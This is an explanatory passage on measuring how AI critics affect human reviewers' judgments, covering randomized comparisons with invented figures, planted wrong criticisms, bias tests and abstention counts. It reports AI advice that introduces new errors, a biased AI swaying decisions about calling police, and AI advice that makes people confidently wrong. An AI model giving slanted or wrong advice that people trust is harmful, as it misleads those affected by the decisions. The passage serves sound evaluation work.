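Suppose the office randomly assigns 1,000 finished cases to a second look without AI and another 1,000 to a second look with AI criticism. Officials change 6% of their judgments in the first group and 21% in the second, so the AI accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points. An independent review then establishes which judgments were correct. All the numbers in the table are invented.

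| Per 1,000 cases | Second look alone | Second look with AI | Attributable to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments changed | 60 | 210 | 150 |
| Repairs (wrong to right) | 40 | 140 | 100 |
| New errors (right to wrong) | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Net gain in correct judgments | 20 | 70 | 50 |

The AI critic corrects two errors for every new one it causes, and raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. Without the first group, the office would have credited it with 7 points. Whether the critic is worth using depends on the kinds of errors involved. If most of the corrections stop small overpayments and most of the new errors are wrongful refusals, the office might reasonably decide to switch it off.

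An office needs more cases to show that an AI improves judgments than to show that it changes them. With 200 cases per group, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the office could be confident about the 15-point difference in changes but not about the 5-point gain in accuracy. With 1,000 per group, the margin is about 3 points, so the office could be confident about both. The margins are wider if each official handles many of the cases.

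The 15 points are also a net figure. Suppose the AI's approval reassured officials in 20 of the 60 cases they would otherwise have changed. The AI then caused 170 changes and prevented 20, which still leaves a net of 150. To detect the prevented changes, the office can run the critic silently on the cases that get only a second look, as Penda did for its comparison group. It can then compare the two groups' cases in which the critic found no fault. If officials change 6% of these cases when they see nothing and 3% when they see a green check mark, the check mark prevents half of the changes.

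### Planting criticisms that are known to be wrong

A critic's real mistakes may be too rare, or be discovered too late, to show how staff respond to them, so planting mistakes gives a quicker answer. In the teaching-video study, the experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted scores that the researchers counted as valid tests. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that were about right. The office needs both figures because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The experts caught 51% of the undeserved praise and 40% of the undeserved criticism, but there were only 9 items of the first kind and 17 of the second.

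The planted errors have to resemble the critic's real mistakes. The experts caught 55% of the planted scores that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off, so planting crude errors would make staff look more vigilant than they are. Tao and colleagues' four types of flaw are a useful model because they imitate common faults of language models. The office should also plant some false approvals, in which the critic finds nothing wrong with a case that contains a known error. It has to correct every planted case before the decision reaches the claimant.

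### Judgments with no answer key

In ethics and policy, nobody may ever establish which judgment was correct, so an organisation can't tell whether AI criticism corrected errors or introduced new ones. It can still compare how much judgments shift after AI criticism with how much they shift after a second look alone. The groups must otherwise go through the same steps, as the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues shows. People with an advisor stated a preference before the conversation, while people without an advisor decided straight away. Stating a preference may make people stick to it, so the comparison mixes the effect of the advice with any effect of committing to an amount first.

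If an ethics committee starts out divided on a question and nearly all the members who change their minds after AI criticism become stricter, the criticism is probably slanted toward strictness. The committee could test this by randomly giving members one of two critics built on different models. If members' conclusions depend on which critic they got, the choice of model is partly determining the outcome.

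Another method is to change a detail that should not affect people's judgments and check whether it does. Researchers can do this without knowing the right answer in each case. In the experiment on mental health emergencies, the man's race or religion should not have affected decisions about calling the police, but it did when people received recommendations from the biased AI. A policy team could similarly change which party proposed a measure and check whether AI criticism increases the party's effect on people's judgments.

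An organisation can also count how often people say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer difficult questions. Access to an AI nearly eliminated refusals, although the researchers had chosen questions on which its advice was wrong. People with the AI were correct about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones brought back some of the refusals, but far from all.

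A committee can count abstentions and requests for more information without knowing the right answer. A drop in abstentions is not always a bad sign, since good criticism can settle a real doubt. To check, the committee could show members the best available reply to the AI's criticism and ask them again. If a member returns to her first view, she had probably changed her mind because she had heard only one side.
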